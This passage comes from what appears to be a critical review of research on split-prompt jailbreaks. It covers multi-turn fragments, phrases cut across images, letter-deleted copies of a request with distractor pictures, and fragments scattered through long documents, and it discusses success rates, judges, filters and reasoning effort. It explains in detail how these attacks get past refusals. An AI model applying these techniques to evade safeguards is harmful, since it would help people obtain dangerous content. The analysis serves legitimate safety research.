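Individual models showed larger differences than that, in both directions. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. On GPT-3.5, the single-turn version was stronger. Every prompt that worked over several turns also worked in a single turn, and a third of the successful prompts worked only in a single turn.

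Gibbs and colleagues call the share of successful prompts that work in only one format the "prompting structure asymmetry". For Claude 3 Opus, it is 50%. But chance could produce a share this high even if format had no effect. Suppose each prompt has a 50% chance of working on each try, whatever its format. If many such prompts are tried once in each format, about two-thirds of those that work at all will work in only one. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that chance could affect the size of the asymmetry. Running each prompt twice in the same format and counting how often the results differ would give a better baseline.

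The direction of the asymmetry is more informative, because chance should favour neither format. But the Claude 3 Opus percentages could come from as few as 12 successful prompts, with five working only over several turns and one only in a single turn. Chance alone would split those six prompts at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

### When the target answers in another language

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* repeats the 21.0% and 24.1% averages from the 2024 paper, so the averages in the two papers count as a single result. It adds a test, with three runs per condition, in which the target had to answer in Caesar-shifted English, Welsh or Tamil. The table gives the success rates from *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*.

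| Target | Cipher, one turn | Cipher, several | Welsh, one turn | Welsh, several | Tamil, one turn | Tamil, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 84% | 72% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 48% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% | 19% | 3% |

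The single-turn version did better in 11 of these 15 comparisons, including all five in Welsh. On GPT-4, spreading the prompt over several turns slightly helped the attack when the answer was in cipher, but nearly stopped it when the answer was in Welsh. These results make it hard to claim that multi-turn attacks are generally stronger.

The success rates are probably too high, because an automated judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 and any score above 0 counted as a success. By that standard, over 40% of the attacks with cipher output succeeded against GPT-3.5, although the hand labels in the 2024 study indicate that it understood at most a quarter of the prompts. The same rule applied to both formats, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates.

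### One image or several

The image experiments adapt the 2023 attack by Gong and colleagues. The attacker prints the pieces of the forbidden phrase in separate images or together in one, and leaves the rest of the instruction as text.

A second pair of versions uses a colour cipher. The images contain words on coloured backgrounds, and two words with the same colour stand for each other. The target uses these pairs to decode a written sentence. The table gives success rates for English requests. The version without the cipher uses black text on white.

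| Target | Plain text | One image | Several images | Colour cipher, one image | Colour cipher, several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% | 21% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% | 42% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% | 11% | 24% |

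*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* gives averages of 16.4% for single images and 28.4% for multiple images. The two aren't quite comparable, because only the second includes the colour cipher. When both include it, the averages are about 17% and 28%, so splitting across images still helped the attacker overall.

Splitting even had opposite effects within a single model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting the phrase across images raised the success rate from 0% to 25%, but splitting the colour cipher lowered it from 9% to 1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern. Most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are many times larger than the standard errors of 2 percentage points or less.

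The comparison between images and plain text is less tightly controlled. The image prompts include instructions to work out the hidden action, avoid naming it, and give detailed steps, while the plain-text version appears to be the bare request. A higher success rate with images could therefore come partly from those instructions. In Jigsaw Puzzles, a similar instruction not to state the question made a large difference on GPT-4o.

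### Refusal or confusion

The researchers in the 2024 study labelled each reply for comprehension to separate refusals from misunderstandings. Six of the eight models understood the multi-turn version less often than the single-turn version. Among prompts that the target model understood, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time in one turn and 36.1% in several. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks may be more effective once a model can follow them.

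Their labels can't fully support this, because every refusal counted as understanding, even if the target rejected the prompt only because it looked like gibberish. The advantage of several turns also came mostly from prompts that required a Caesar-cipher answer. Among understood prompts, the rates for these were 38.6% in one turn and 54.1% in several, compared with 22.9% and 26.7% for prompts that required an answer in ordinary English.

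The 2025 paper uses a more careful measure, the decryption success rate. A second automated judge receives the plain English request and the target's reply, and decides whether the target decoded the request correctly. A refusal can count as correct decoding if it fits the request. If a target refuses a harmless programming question as dangerous, the judge records a failure to decode.

This measure shows that some low attack success rates mostly reflect the targets' failure to read the request, rather than safety. Requests in Welsh and Tamil images succeeded only 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% for English images. But the targets decoded just 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil images, compared with 44.82% when the same languages were given as text.

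The success rates also conflict with this measure. GPT-4o supposedly answered 86% of the harmful requests sent as single Welsh images, yet it decoded only 3.6% of such images. These figures can't both be right if success means answering the attacker's request. The attack judge may have given small positive scores to replies about something else. There are no comparable decoding rates for the Welsh test of one turn against several, so GPT-4's fall from 58% to 4% could be due to refusal, confusion or both.

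*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* also encoded harmless requests in the image formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of them, while GPT-4o refused 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have resisted many of the image attacks because of their format, which would also explain why splitting affected it so unevenly.

Researchers can measure confusion separately from refusal by using harmless tasks that models have no reason to refuse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) includes an experiment that tests versions of each task in one to eight pieces, with wording as close as possible to the original. Running such tasks alongside a split-prompt attack would show how much of any drop in the attack's success came from misunderstanding.

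### The model's own replies

The paired experiments are good evidence that structure can change the outcome of an attack, especially for images. They don't show which part of the structure is responsible, because the two versions contain the same user text but the multi-turn version also contains the target's reply to each message.

That extra text can be substantial. In the example that Gibbs and colleagues publish, Claude 3 Opus refused the single-turn version but answered the multi-turn one. Before the last turn, it had repeated the growing list of substitutions after nearly every message and offered several times to apply them, in effect agreeing to decode the request. The repetition or the offers could have affected the result more than the division into turns. A control could replace each of the model's replies with the same short acknowledgement.

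A harmless exchange before a harmful request seems to have little effect on refusal in itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that detects an internal refusal signal in a model. The signal appeared in 93.0% of cases when the harmful request came alone, and in 89.5% when a harmless question and its answer came before the same request. The test covered only one earlier exchange and measured the signal, not the final reply.

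Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reach a compatible conclusion about attacks that escalate gradually or refine their strategy. In controlled tests, the success of these attacks depended more on how the attacker organised the harmful aim across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. These attacks do not send fixed fragments, so the result may not carry over to Jigsaw Puzzles.

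The design of *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) would suit research on split-prompt attacks well. The researchers send each of 60 final requests, with identical wording, either alone, after a harmless exchange, after a larger request that the model refused, or after an unrelated refusal. They repeat each condition ten times on nine models to separate the effect of the earlier turns from random variation. The harmless exchange shows whether any earlier conversation would have had the same effect.

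Experiments without such controls still suggest that the effect of using several turns varies by model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates for harmful tasks given to AI agents. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test, and four in the single-turn test. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, and the paper does not treat the comparison as controlled.

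### Newer tests with images

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tests whether the medium matters when nothing is split. The researchers moved whole harmful instructions into images without changing their meaning. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 11.6 points over plain text across three models. The increase over attacks that already used an image was smaller. Some of the danger of image attacks therefore comes from the image, so a study of splitting needs a single-image control to avoid attributing the image's effect to splitting.

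Attacks that require reassembly may be harder to defend against. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports that prompting or extra training largely stopped attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model when the harmful instruction was plainly visible in the image. An attack that made the model reconstruct the request from both image and text was harder to stop. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about splitting than the paired images are.

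Researchers can also use matched inputs to study what happens inside a model. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tests adapted versions of Llama 3 8B on harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and transformed versions. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful plain requests from harmless ones, and these were almost perfect in the middle layers. On the transformed requests, the same classifiers were near chance (50%) in the early layers and reached only about 80% accuracy in later ones. The researchers then copied internal activity from the plain harmful requests into the model as it answered the transformed ones. They concluded that the model failed to refuse partly because its plain-text safety mechanism responded more weakly to the transformed requests.

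## Requests with missing letters: hiding meaning while keeping it recoverable

Reza and colleagues describe a tradeoff between hiding a request and keeping it recoverable. The Welsh and Tamil images are an extreme case because the targets could hardly ever read them. In their own attack, Reza and colleagues delete letters from a request, so they can vary the amount of hiding in small steps and measure how the success rate changes.

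### A sentence that loses its letters

Suppose the assistant that must not discuss baking cakes receives the request "how to bake a lemon cake", which is 24 characters including spaces. With two letters missing, it reads "how to bke a lemn cake", and the assistant recognises the topic just as easily. With four missing, it reads "hw to bke a lmon cae". A person can still work it out, but a filter that searches for "bake" or "cake" finds neither. With twelve missing, only "o t ae a n c" is left, and the assistant can't recover the request.

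The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(recovered) × P(not refused | recovered) × P(useful | recovered and not refused)

The vertical bar means "given that". A target that refuses before working out the request counts as not having recovered it. Deleting letters lowers the first probability and should raise the second. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect.

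| Letters missing | Recovered | Not refused | Useful | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| A fifth | 95% | 60% | 90% | 51.3% |
| Half | 30% | 80% | 90% | 21.6% |

The attack's chance of success is the product of the chance that the target can read the request and the chance that it lets the request through, so what matters is the proportional change in each. Removing the first fifth of the letters makes the target twelve times as likely to let the request through and only a twentieth less likely to read it. Going from a fifth to half raises the chance of letting it through by only a third and cuts the chance of reading it by more than two-thirds, so success falls.

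The formula doesn't explain why the second probability should rise, since a target that has recovered the request has the same information as one that received it whole. Reza and colleagues measure how well a damaged request hides its meaning from other models, instead of measuring that probability. They acknowledge that their measure is only a stand-in for what happens inside the target.

### Five damaged copies

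The attack sends five copies of the request, each missing about a fifth of its characters, instead of cutting the request into pieces as the earlier attacks did. One copy of the cake request might read "hw to bke a lmon cae" and another "how o bak a lemn ake". Each lacks four letters, but no letter is missing from both, so together they contain the whole sentence. The prompt also lists the positions of the missing characters and tells the target to work out the request and answer it without writing the request out.

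If the deletions were independent, a given character would be missing from all five copies with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Every character of a 50-character request would then appear in at least one copy about 98% of the time. With half of the characters missing from each copy, that chance drops to about 20%. At the usual deletion rate of 20%, then, the prompt hides the request only from a reader that looks at one copy at a time or can't combine them.

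A script selects the copies, so the deletions are not quite independent. It makes many copies at random, discards any that still contain the whole harmful keyword, and gives priority to those whose embeddings are far from the keyword's and from each other's. It does this without querying the target, whereas DrAttack and DRA both adjust their prompts based on the target's replies.

### Fragments carried by images

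The copies can be sent as text, as text printed in an image, or as a mixture of the two. The earlier *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) printed a whole request in an image, as the heading of an empty numbered list, and asked the model in a harmless text message to fill in the list. When the same words were sent entirely as text, the attack succeeded on 60% of questions for one open model, 30% for another and 0% for a third. With the heading and list in an image, it succeeded on 92%, 90% and 82%. The third model handled text poorly without an image, which probably explains its 0%.

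The plain version did worse on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that accepted images, because OpenAI ran a tool that read the text in images and checked it for harm. Gong and colleagues therefore split the sensitive phrase across three images, as one might split "bake a cake" into "bak", "e a ca" and "ke". They tested this on 50 questions and counted a question as a success if any of several attempts worked.

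| Version | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 18% | 28% |
| Whole phrase in one image | 34% | 48% |
| Whole phrase, almost invisible against its background | 52% | 56% |
| Phrase cut across three images | 70% | 62% |

Cutting the phrase worked best on both models, but a near-invisible font produced much of the gain without cutting. On GPT-4o, the two methods differed by three questions. One of the two prompts for the cut version also told the model not to name the action it had pieced together, much as in Jigsaw Puzzles, so the gain may not come from cutting alone.

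*Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a request into milder sub-questions, rather than pieces of a phrase, and prints them in images. A grid of 12 images holds three sub-questions and nine trivia questions, and the prompt tells the target model to address the three sub-questions together. On three open Qwen3-VL models, this succeeded on 48% to 58% of requests, compared with 12% to 20% when the same questions were given as text. When a single image held the whole original question, the rate was 9% to 22%. Dividing the request into sub-questions therefore raised the success rate considerably, but the sub-questions are also less blunt than the original, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of milder wording.

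Images have no such general advantage when the copies are damaged. Moving all five copies from text into an image raised the average success rate per attempt on nine of the 19 models that Reza and colleagues tested and lowered it on ten. Perhaps the missing letters already have most of the effect that the image would have.

### Measuring recovery and concealment

To measure recovery, Reza and colleagues gave the disguised requests to models from two open families and told them to write out the originals. They compared the reconstructions with the originals by exact match, character overlap and embedding similarity. A judge model also scored whether each reconstruction kept the meaning of the request.

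They measured concealment in two ways. One was the similarity between the embeddings of the disguised request and its harmful keyword, using CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared space. The other was the share of disguised requests that WildGuard, a safety classifier, flagged as harmful. The table compares random letter removal with three other disguises. FlipAttack reverses the characters, CS-DJ splits the request into sub-questions printed among unrelated pictures, and Shuffle Inconsistency scrambles the words.

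| Disguise | Meaning recovered | Similarity to keyword | Flagged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 6.75% | 0.706 | 1.54% |
| Letter removal (20%) | 98.75% | 0.703 | 8.00% |
| CS-DJ | 96.00% | 0.784 | 31.44% |
| Shuffle Inconsistency | 52.63% | 0.784 | 70.75% |

Letter removal comes out as the best compromise, since WildGuard flags only FlipAttack's reversed text less often, and these models can hardly read it. But models differ in which disguises they can read. FlipAttack succeeded on 93.20% of requests to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so that model must be able to read reversed text, and FlipAttack would look like the better disguise for it.

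The concealment figures also lack a baseline, because Reza and colleagues report neither the similarity between a keyword and an unrelated harmless sentence nor how often WildGuard flags the undisguised requests. CLIP scores CS-DJ and Shuffle Inconsistency as equally revealing, but WildGuard flags Shuffle Inconsistency more than twice as often. Reza and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement and treat the two measures as capturing different aspects of concealment.

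### The peak at moderate removal

As more letters went missing, the success rate generally rose and then fell, as the tradeoff predicts. One test of this used 250 requests sent as text and also measured the effect of listing the positions of the missing characters. A request counted as a success if any of five attempts worked.

| Target | Positions listed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
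|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 64.4% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 35.6% | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 32.0% | 56.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | No | 8.8% | 18.8% | 46.4% |

Attack success peaks at 20% of letters removed for the smaller model but is still rising at 30% for the larger one. This fits the product formula if the larger model reads damaged text better and refuses readable requests more often, because extra damage would then reduce its refusals more and its comprehension less. The difference also means no single amount of removal is best for every target.

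Listing the positions raised success in all six comparisons, by 13 to 38 points. Reza and colleagues attribute this to easier recovery, but the results at 10% removal are hard to explain that way. A model as large as Qwen3.5-35B should hardly need the list when it has five copies that each lack only one character in ten, yet the list raised attack success on it from 8.8% to 32.0%. The list may also work by making the prompt look more like a puzzle, which Schulhoff and colleagues call task deflection. Measuring recovery with and without the list would settle whether easier recovery explains the gain.

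### Distractor images and softer wording

Two of the five versions of the attack add pictures that carry no part of the request. For the cake example, a script would generate pictures of cakes in many settings, such as a shop window or a wedding, and place several beside the damaged copies. Reza and colleagues compared these "distractor images" with random photographs on seven models. The distractor images did better in every comparison, by an average of 11 points when the copies were all in text and 7 when some were in images.

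However, adding pictures is not reliably better than leaving them out. When the copies were all in text, related pictures raised the best-of-five success rate on nine of the 19 models, lowered it on nine and left it unchanged on one. When some of the copies were in images, which was tested on two models, the benefit of adding more pictures levelled off at around six.

"Distraction" is also a doubtful name for what the related pictures do. A picture of a cake should remind the assistant of the forbidden topic, and an unrelated picture would presumably distract it better. The related pictures may instead help the target guess a damaged word. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their trivia questions. On two of three models, the questions least related to the request worked better than random ones, by 11 and 5 points. On the third, the choice of questions made almost no difference,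 and the attack succeeded 57% of the time without any trivia, compared with 58% with it. Their claim that the attack is ineffective without distraction doesn't hold for that model.

The prompt's wording also contributes to the attack's success. The original prompt tells the target to disregard ethics and safety and forbids words typical of refusals. When Reza and colleagues replaced both parts with milder instructions, average success on four open models fell from 93.1% to 85.7%. Most of the drop came from Qwen3.5-35B, where success fell from 98.4% to 78.0%.

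These are again best-of-five rates, which can hide a larger effect on single attempts. The test also lacks a control with the request in one piece, which Yang and colleagues included. The closest substitute is the condition with a tenth of the letters missing and no positions listed. Its rate of 35.6% on Qwen3.5-4B suggests that the instructions account for much of the attack's success on that model, while its rate of 8.8% on Qwen3.5-35B suggests that they account for less there.

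### Five tries against one

*Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* reports that the new attacks beat the strongest rival on all 19 models, but the comparison is uneven. The new attacks and Shuffle Inconsistency got five attempts per request and were counted as successful if any attempt worked. The other four rivals got one attempt because, the paper says, they produce the same input each time. An appendix gives the average success rate per attempt, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows the best new attack and the best rival for each closed model, as judged by a classifier released with HarmBench.

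| Target | New attack, best of five | New attack, per attempt | Best rival, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 74.67% | 34.21% | 14.40% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.80% | 41.41% | 7.60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.33% | 18.21% | 5.73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98.13% | 80.77% | 88.27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.80% | 89.47% | 93.20% |

When success is measured per attempt, the new attacks have the highest success rate on 13 of the 19 models. A rival attack does better on both Gemini models and on four of the 14 open models. On the two GPT models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the new attacks' success rates fall by about half but remain well above those of their rivals.

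Giving the rival attacks five attempts per request would not close that gap. For a given average success rate, the best-of-five rate is highest when every request is equally likely to succeed. Even then, the best rivals would reach about 54% on GPT-5.4-nano, 33% on GPT-5.4-mini and 26% on Claude Haiku 4.5, still below the new attacks. All three are small models, and none of the five closed models was its developer's flagship, so the results don't show how well the new attacks would work against the strongest systems.

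Other experiments confirm that a single attempt can seriously understate a rival method's success rate. In Gong and colleagues' own tests, FigStep's success rate on one model rose from about 60% with one attempt to 90% with five. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole CS-DJ procedure five times on three Qwen3-VL models, and its success rates rose from 34%, 39% and 56% in one run to 70%, 74% and 82% for the best of five.

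The result for CS-DJ, a rival attack, looks wrong for a different reason. Reza and colleagues report that it succeeded on 0.67% of requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, while Chen and colleagues got 38.53% in a single run on the same model and the same 750 requests. The two teams used different judges, but their figures for CS-DJ on Gemini-2.5-Flash were close, at 44.93% and 40.53%, so a difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation than the judging. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the new attacks' large lead on Qwen3-VL-8B deserves less weight.

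### Input filters

Reza and colleagues did not test their attack on a target protected by an input filter, and they do not claim that it is robust to one. WildGuard's 8% comes from a separate test of the disguised requests, so it doesn't measure how many complete attacks would get past a filter and still draw a harmful answer.

The other image attacks were tested against filters. Gong and colleagues ran a text-reading tool on FigStep's images, which show the whole request, and it detected the text about 89% of the time. But Llama 2 classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. A filter can therefore read an image correctly and still miss a harmful request if its classifier is weak.

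Chen and colleagues tested three input filters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the attacks. The strongest filter, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about text and images before classifying them, lowered the success rate by 3 to 9 points. It flagged 14.9% of the inputs meant for two of the target models but only 3.6% of those meant for the third. An input filter checks only the input, so the inputs must have differed between the tests. The smaller reduction on the third model is therefore weak evidence about that model.

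Damaged copies might be easier to catch than questions hidden among trivia, because users rarely send five near-identical garbled sentences with lists of missing positions. A defender could also use those lists in a short program that lines up the copies, fills the gaps and passes the restored sentence to an ordinary filter, provided the program could first read any copies printed in images.

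## Fragments scattered through long documents

Reza and colleagues kept their damaged copies close together in one prompt. But people also give language models contracts, case files and whole books, and an attacker can scatter fragments through such a document, thousands of words apart. Fu and colleagues tested this on 15 models with up to 64,000 tokens of text, about the length of a short novel. They left every word legible, so the target model did not have to decode any. They ended every prompt with the same neutral question, rather than an instruction pressing the model to comply.

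### One request in four forms

Suppose again that an assistant must not discuss baking cakes. In each version of the test, the attacker inserts one or more "facts" into a document and then asks the assistant for the full procedure those facts describe.

| Form | Facts in the document |
|---|---|
| Request stated whole | "Write a tutorial on how to bake a cake" |
| Two complementary pieces | A list of ingredients; the steps for mixing and baking them |
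| Chain of three | Beat butter and sugar; stir eggs and flour into the beaten mixture; bake the resulting batter |
| Four pieces with an unstated link | The dessert is light, sweet and sliced at birthdays; it rises without yeast; it uses equal weights of butter, sugar, eggs and flour; it needs 25 minutes in a medium oven |

With two pieces, the assistant only has to combine the facts. In the chain, each fact refers back to the one before it, so the assistant has to follow them in order. In the last form, no fact names the dessert, so the assistant has to infer from the first two that it is a sponge cake, then recognise the other two as the recipe.

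No single fragment may state the request, because the target model could then answer without reassembling anything. The fragments must imply the request when read together, because otherwise an unhelpful reply might mean only that nobody could have recovered it. One Gemini model wrote the fragments, and a different one checked all 300 sets. The second model found no fragment that stated a full request, and judged that 295 of the sets implied it. Leaving out the other five changed the results by at most about 2 percentage points on the two models that the researchers rechecked.

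The checking model also found some sign of danger in at least one fragment in 161 of the 300 sets. In a published example about a weapon, the first fragment names the weapon. A target could refuse such a set without combining the fragments, and one that answers does so despite a visible sign of danger, so the experiment tests splitting more than concealment.

### Fragments that supply the answer

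The cake fragments contain quantities and an oven time, while the whole request contains only a command. The real fragments also contain more detail than the original request, because the model that wrote them could add technical information. A target model given the whole request has to supply the forbidden knowledge itself, but with the fragments it mostly has to organise material already in the document. This resembles summarising, which models may be less inclined to refuse.

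The whole request is also an odd "fact" to insert, because it is a command in the middle of a book, followed by a question about a procedure that the book doesn't contain. When Fu and colleagues tried this form with harmless requests, accuracy fell to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Some of the apparent safety of whole requests in long documents may therefore come from the target model failing at an awkward task. A closer control would insert the complete procedure as a single piece, so that the two versions differed only in the splitting.

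This design limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack, because someone who can write fragments containing the ingredients and the method already has most of the recipe. The judge is given the original request and the reply but not the document, so it can't measure how much the target added. The results are therefore good evidence of when models decline to answer, but much weaker evidence of how much they would help an attacker who lacked the knowledge.

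### The gap between whole and split requests

Fu and colleagues used the first 100 requests in AdvBench. They inserted the facts at random positions in text from old books, making prompts of about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, and also tested the facts with no added text. They tested each request in four forms at each of the three lengths, so each model received 1,200 prompts. A reply counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top score of 5. The table gives the average share of safe replies across the 15 models.

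| Added text | Stated whole | Two pieces | Chain of three | Four pieces, unstated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

The top row is perhaps the most surprising, because it shows that most of the effect doesn't depend on a long document. With no added text, the fragments sit next to each other, yet the safe rate is 40 to 48 points lower than for the whole request.

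Averaged over the three split forms, the gap was 44.4 points with no added text (95% confidence interval 40.4 to 48.4) and 52.6 points at both longer lengths. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of requests but not from the choice of models, which varied widely. Their safe rates on two-piece requests with no added text ranged from 7% to 91%.

Long documents weakened refusal in many of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, but most of the average decline occurred by 16,000 tokens. The average safe rate for split requests fell from 55.6% with no added text to 43.2% at that length, then dropped only another 1.3 points by 64,000 tokens. Some models became safer as the document grew. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents with padded contexts, also found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with length and rose markedly for some models.

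The three split forms differ from one another by only 5 to 8 points at any length. Fu and colleagues caution against reading their order as evidence that harder reasoning makes models less safe, because the forms also differ in the number of fragments and in how openly the fragments refer to one another.

Several repeat tests support the main gap between whole and split requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, three models averaged at least 97% safe responses at every length when the request was whole. When it was split, their average fell from 80.6% with no added text to 47.3% at 64,000 tokens. Two models showed a similar pattern on 100 HarmBench requests. Using a new set of fragments written by a Qwen model changed the results by an average of 3.4 points for the one target model tested.

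The gap appeared in every category of harm, though its size varied. Safety rates for whole requests were similar for cybercrime (97.7%) and harassment (97.0%), but after splitting they fell to 32.6% and 62.0%. One possible reason is that a fragment about software often reads like ordinary technical documentation, while a fragment about tormenting someone is unpleasant even by itself.

### What counts as safe

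In this experiment, a reply counts as "safe" if it gets anything below the top score. A refusal gets a 1. A reply gets a 4 if it includes explicitly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request, so an incomplete answer can count as safe. For example, the judge might well give a 4 to a reply that included half the cake recipe but left out the oven temperature.

Fu and colleagues give a clear example of this. GPT-oss-20b, the smaller of two open models from OpenAI, received a split request about exploiting a software vulnerability. Its reasoning included a plan to present the material as educational, and its reply explained the attack step by step. The judge scored the reply 4. The researchers label it partly harmful, but their rule counts it toward the model's safe rate.

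Replies counted as safe could include warnings, vague generalities, partial instructions and misunderstandings as well as refusals, so a 60% safe rate doesn't mean that models refused 60% of the requests. A more lenient definition of a successful attack would make the attack look stronger, probably more so for split requests than for whole ones, which already had very high safe rates.

The scores seem consistent. When three automated judges scored replies from four of the models, they gave identical scores 96% to 97% of the time. This agreement makes the results less dependent on one judge, but it doesn't establish whether 5 was the right cutoff. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that human readers would help with partial answers, where the cutoff matters most.

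### Failure to recover and failure to refuse

A reply counts as unsafe only if it fulfils the original request, so the target must have recovered that request from the fragments. Safe replies are harder to interpret, because the target may have refused the request or failed to reconstruct it.

To measure confusion separately, Fu and colleagues wrote harmless requests on similar subjects and split them in the same three ways. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash correctly reassembled 95% to 100% of them in every condition, including the longest documents. All the published figures for these two models are multiples of 5, so each may rest on as few as 20 requests. With so few, the difference between 95% and 100% would mean little, though widespread confusion would still have shown up.

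When harmful requests were split into two pieces in a 64,000-token context, the safe rate was 44% for GPT-oss-120b and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Since GPT-oss-120b had almost no trouble with harmless fragments, most of its safe replies were probably refusals or partial answers. But Fu and colleagues point out that the test with harmless fragments can't show what happened in any particular harmful case.

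Confusion also can't explain why safe rates fell in longer documents. If the added text made the fragments harder to find, the target would fulfil fewer of the requests and the safe rate would rise.

Models often find information less reliably in the middle of a long text than at either end, so Fu and colleagues also tested whether the fragments' position mattered. They placed the fragments in four regions of the document, from the start to the end, and GPT-oss-120b's safe rate barely changed.

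### Distance and surrounding text

Fu and colleagues compared fragments placed side by side with fragments spread through the whole document, and the distance between fragments mattered on one of the two models tested. The table shows these results at 16,000 tokens alongside the main experiment's averages for the same models with no added text.

| Target | No added text | 16,000 tokens, fragments together | 16,000 tokens, fragments scattered |
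|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91.3% | 79.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 89.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

On GPT-oss-120b, adding the text but keeping the fragments together lowered the safe rate by 12 points, and scattering them lowered it by another 21. On GPT-oss-20b, the added text accounted for nearly all of the drop. Even in a 1,000-token document, about two pages, scattering the fragments lowered GPT-oss-120b's safe rate from 92.3% to 77.0%. Spreading them over a quarter of the document had much the same effect as spreading them over all of it.

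The subject of the surrounding text also affected the safe rate. Fu and colleagues replaced the old books with background material on the topic of each request, written by an uncensored model and containing no harmful instructions. In the cake example, this would mean hiding the fragments in a history of baking instead of a Victorian novel. The average safe rate at 4,000 tokens was 80% in related text and 68.7% in unrelated text. The difference grew to 32.3 points by 64,000 tokens.

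Fu and colleagues suggest that related text makes the harmful purpose clearer, while unrelated text camouflages it. A simpler possibility is that the related text keeps mentioning the forbidden topic and the target model reacts to those mentions. Putting harmless fragments in the related text and asking the same neutral question would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an attacker who chooses the document would choose an unrelated one. A search tool that fetches documents on the user's topic would tend to supply related text, so the main results may overstate the danger with such tools.

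### More reasoning effort

GPT-oss-120b has low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning it writes before it replies. Fu and colleagues ran the split requests at each setting and changed nothing else about the model.

| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With no added text, medium effort produced almost all of the available gain in the safe rate. In the longest documents, high effort raised the safe rate by 51 percentage points over low effort, but more than a third of the replies still fulfilled the harmful request. At low effort, requests split into four pieces had the lowest safe rate, at 21%, compared with 31% for those split into two. High effort raised both to roughly 80%.

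Fu and colleagues compared average safe rates with the number of reasoning tokens used at each effort level. The safe rate was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. (These averages must include document lengths beyond the three in the main experiment. The low-effort rates at two of those lengths were 72% and 12%, so the average over all three would be at least 28%.) Medium effort used 220 tokens and high effort 599. The published efficiency figures imply about 50 tokens for low effort.

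Going from low to medium effort therefore gained about 22 points per 100 extra tokens, while going from medium to high gained only about 4. Fu and colleagues describe this as a basic tradeoff between safety and efficiency. Still, 599 tokens is less than 1% of a 64,000-token document, although a token usually costs more to write than to read. The expense would matter more to a service that ran every short, harmless question at high effort.

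Earlier studies found less benefit from extra reasoning on harmful requests. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. More reasoning often drove attack success towards zero on tasks with clear rules, such as ignoring a planted instruction while doing arithmetic. Results were mixed on requests for harmful information, because attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that extra reasoning in open models similarly helped against planted instructions but made little difference on harmful requests.

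The results may differ because a model can recognise a plainly harmful request without much thought, so extra reasoning adds little. In the long-document test, the request becomes clear only once the model has put the facts together, and a model with 50 tokens of reasoning may begin its answer before it has considered what the facts are for. But GPT-oss-120b is only one model, and the studies also used different requests and judges.

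### The reasoning traces

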